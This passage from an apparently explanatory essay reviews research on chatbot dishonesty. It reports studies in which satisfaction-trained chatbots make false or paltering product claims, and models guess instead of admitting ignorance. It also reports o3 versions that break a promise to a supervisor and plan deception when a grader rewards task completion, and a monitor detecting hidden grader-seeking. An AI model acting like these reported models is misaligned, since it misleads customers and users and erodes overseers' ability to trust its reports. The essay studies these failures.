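|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | True | False | True |
| B | 0.7 | True | False | False |
| C | 0.3 | False | True | False |
| D | 0.1 | False | True | True |
| **r** | | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0 |
| **BI** | | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |

For the sincere chatbot, M₁ is 0.8, M₀ is 0.2, σ is about 0.32 and q is 0.5, which gives a correlation, r, of about 0.95. The liar has the same low index because its claims depend just as closely on its beliefs. Landes gives the example of a friend who always claims to have slept less than he did. If he says three hours, you can infer that he slept longer. A low index therefore doesn't show that a chatbot is honest unless r is also positive.

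A high index shows that the claims don't follow the measured beliefs, but the measurements may be wrong. *Did you lie?* (2026) points out that we must establish what a model believes before we can call its false statement a lie rather than an error, and it doesn't claim that any existing technique is enough by itself. The probability a model gives in a quiz may not guide what it says in a sales conversation. We also can't calculate the index for a chatbot that makes the same claim every time. A chatbot that praises every product regardless of its faults is a very good example of indifference, but it has no M₀, which the formula requires.

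These problems affect the paper's most striking scores, 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o. The researchers calculated them only from scenarios in which the product had a known fault. If a model's beliefs hardly vary, the correlation may be low whatever it claims. (The table of scores also lists correlations that are ten times too large to match them.)

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) takes an approach that someone who denies that chatbots have beliefs may prefer. It sets in advance whether the model has access to the information it needs, then judges whether the response is appropriate. For example, it checks whether the model invents a figure that is missing from a supplied document.

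### Training a chatbot to satisfy customers

The stronger evidence in *Machine Bullshit* comes from a simulated shop. A chatbot helps a customer choose among three products, and the customer can see only the prices. The researchers varied what the chatbot knew about the cheapest product. It either had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or had no information listed about it. They compared two small Llama models before and after training that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. For Llama-3-8b, the share of replies claiming that the product had the feature changed as follows:

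| What the chatbot knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In one conversation, the customer wanted an OLED television. Before the training, the chatbot said its information didn't specify the panel type for two of the options. Afterward, it said the same two could offer "deeper blacks, more vibrant colors" and a wider viewing angle.

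The training raised the Bullshit Index by 0.285. The models' claims about the products changed much more than their measured beliefs, so the training had mainly made them less likely to report those beliefs, rather than more confused. This is close to bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, except that the models may not have any purpose of their own. They weren't completely indifferent to truth, since they still made the claim more often when it was true.

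The researchers also counted four kinds of bullshit:

- *Empty rhetoric* is fluent language that adds no substance.
- *Weasel words* are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement.
- *Paltering* is misleading people with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks.
- *Unverified claims* are confident statements without evidence.

All four kinds became more common in the shop after training, with paltering up by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%. Paltering also became the most harmful kind, and its estimated effect on the quality of customers' decisions nearly doubled. In a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, each kind increased by only about 8% to 10%.

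These counts are weaker evidence of indifference than the claims about products. A palterer has to know which statements are true to choose them, so he is more like Frankfurt's liar than Frankfurt's bullshitter. Weasel words may also be honest caution. Human judges hardly agreed about which replies contained bullshit. Their agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The language model that did the counting matched the majority of the human judges 70% to 90% of the time, but a majority verdict means little when the judges disagree so much.

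The shop results show that training can make a chatbot more indifferent to truth, but not that all training on human feedback does so, because these trainers rewarded the chatbot only for how satisfied customers were at the time.

### Whether rewarded guessing is indifference

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

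Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to both stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns patterns in text, but birthdays don't follow a pattern. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a model's error rate when generating text is at least roughly twice its error rate when sorting valid statements from invalid ones. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

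The second stage could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". On such a test, even a wild guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365, so developers who want high scores have a reason to train their models to guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it must be and penalizing wrong answers accordingly. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right then has an expected score of:

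p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only if p, the model's confidence in its answer, is greater than t, the required confidence. If t is 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model with 80% confidence has an expected loss of one point if it answers and would score better by declining.

A model that learns to guess may not be indifferent to truth. A student who guesses on a multiple-choice exam usually picks the answer she thinks is most likely to be right. She cares whether her answer is true, but not whether she knows it. Her guess misleads nobody, because examiners expect students to guess. But someone who asks a chatbot for the date of an event will normally assume it has some basis for its answer.

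Rewarding guesses makes a model's confident wording independent of how good its evidence is, which on DeVilling's account is enough for bullshit. The answers themselves can still depend on the truth. But if the model had no information favoring one date over another for Kalai's birthday, the truth could not have influenced which date it gave. The same is probably true of the docket number that ChatGPT gave for *Varghese*.

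### Models that aim to please the grader

Engineers can reward correct answers instead of ones people find satisfying, but the model may still learn to give whatever answer is rewarded rather than the correct one. These are the same answer until the grader rewards something other than correctness.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training, and trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. According to one set of documents, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. Another set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although breaking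 the promise would let it complete a coding task.

A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, but 9% of the time when the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A test that tempted the models to falsify reports gave similar results. In one case, the late version described its plan as explicit deception in its written reasoning and went ahead anyway.

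The late version evidently had the information it needed to be honest, but its honesty depended largely on the expected reward. Frankfurt's bullshitter attends to the facts only so far as they serve his purpose, and this model fits that description better than one that invents a birthday. A chatbot like this could also answer every factual question correctly as long as it expected a grader to reward correct answers, so accuracy alone can't rule out indifference to truth.

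However, the experiment tested promises and reports in coding tasks, not answers to factual questions, and OpenAI's customers never used these versions of o3. The tendency also varies between models. Højmark and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. This training increased the shift toward the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. They also cite Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of the training episodes sampled, a monitor found internal signs that the model was taking account of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

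### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis scores factual knowledge similarly to how Kalai and colleagues propose. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes the firm's test, which consists of difficult questions. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses a point for a wrong one, and gets zero for declining to answer. Scores run from −100 to 100.

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0, so they were wrong almost as often as they were right. Artificial Analysis later put Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 33. In the most recent ranking from Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48. (The firm replaced some of the questions in October 2026, so old and new scores aren't strictly comparable.)

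Models have improved more by answering more questions correctly than by declining more often. GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right and scored 20, which implies that it got about 37% wrong and declined or only partly answered 6%. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and scored 46, implying about 22% wrong and 10% declined or partly answered. Fable 5.1 still gave a wrong answer about two-thirds of the time when it didn't give the right one.

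A model can also avoid wrong answers without being sensitive to truth. In an earlier ranking from Artificial Analysis, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so a model can get a perfect score by declining every question.

Test makers have begun to change the incentives that Kalai and colleagues criticized. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its main index of model ability, which now gives 5% of its weight to avoiding false answers on this test and 10% to accuracy. Another of its indexes includes questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an option to decline. The original exam was one of the nine tests that gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

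Chatbots still sometimes get easy questions wrong. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test that measures how often models answer easy questions correctly every time. The best model scored 92.4%.

### What searching and reasoning have changed

Many chatbots can now search before they answer. Kalai and colleagues note that this reduces false answers, and on Fisher's view a chatbot that really checks its answers is no longer bullshitting. But if a search finds nothing, a chatbot can still score better by guessing on a test that gives no credit for admitting that it found nothing. A search for *Varghese* would have found no such case, but that would have helped Schwartz only if it had changed ChatGPT's answer.

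Models also make mistakes about documents they are given. The company Vectara tests whether models' summaries are faithful to their sources. The software vendor CodingFleet reports mid-2026 results from this test, with error rates of 9.3% for GPT-5.5 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Step-by-step reasoning can also serve as a check. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Reasoning is less clearly useful when a model lacks a fact. CodingFleet reports that reasoning makes false answers two to three times as common, but *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found some of the lowest rates of false answers among Claude models that reasoned first. In *Machine Bullshit*, telling GPT-4o-mini to reason before answering increased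 its paltering by 11.5%.

### Differences between models and between questions

Indifference to truth in the thin sense now varies so much between models that it makes little sense to attribute it to chatbots in general. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* measured how often models gave a wrong answer instead of declining when asked questions beyond their knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so 98% to 99% of the time, but the small versions of its successor, GPT-5, did so 3% to 4% of the time. Google's small Gemma models gave wrong answers 89% to 97% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude models averaged 11%. Some newer models probably decline to state facts they know, but that fault isn't indifference to truth.

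Newer models aren't better at everything. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) asked five models for computer code and checked whether the software packages they mentioned existed. The models had invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages. In an earlier study, the best model of 2024 had invented 3.6%. All five models are newer than that one, though none is among today's strongest.

The same model may also respond differently to two questions about the same thing. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that don't exist. The models answered falsely 16.2% of the time when asked whether a concept existed, but 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. They often had the information that should have stopped them from explaining the concept, but didn't use it unless they were asked whether the concept existed. Fisher's prompt about John Major presupposed that he had fallen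 in a pond, and Schwartz's request for more cases presupposed that there were more to find.
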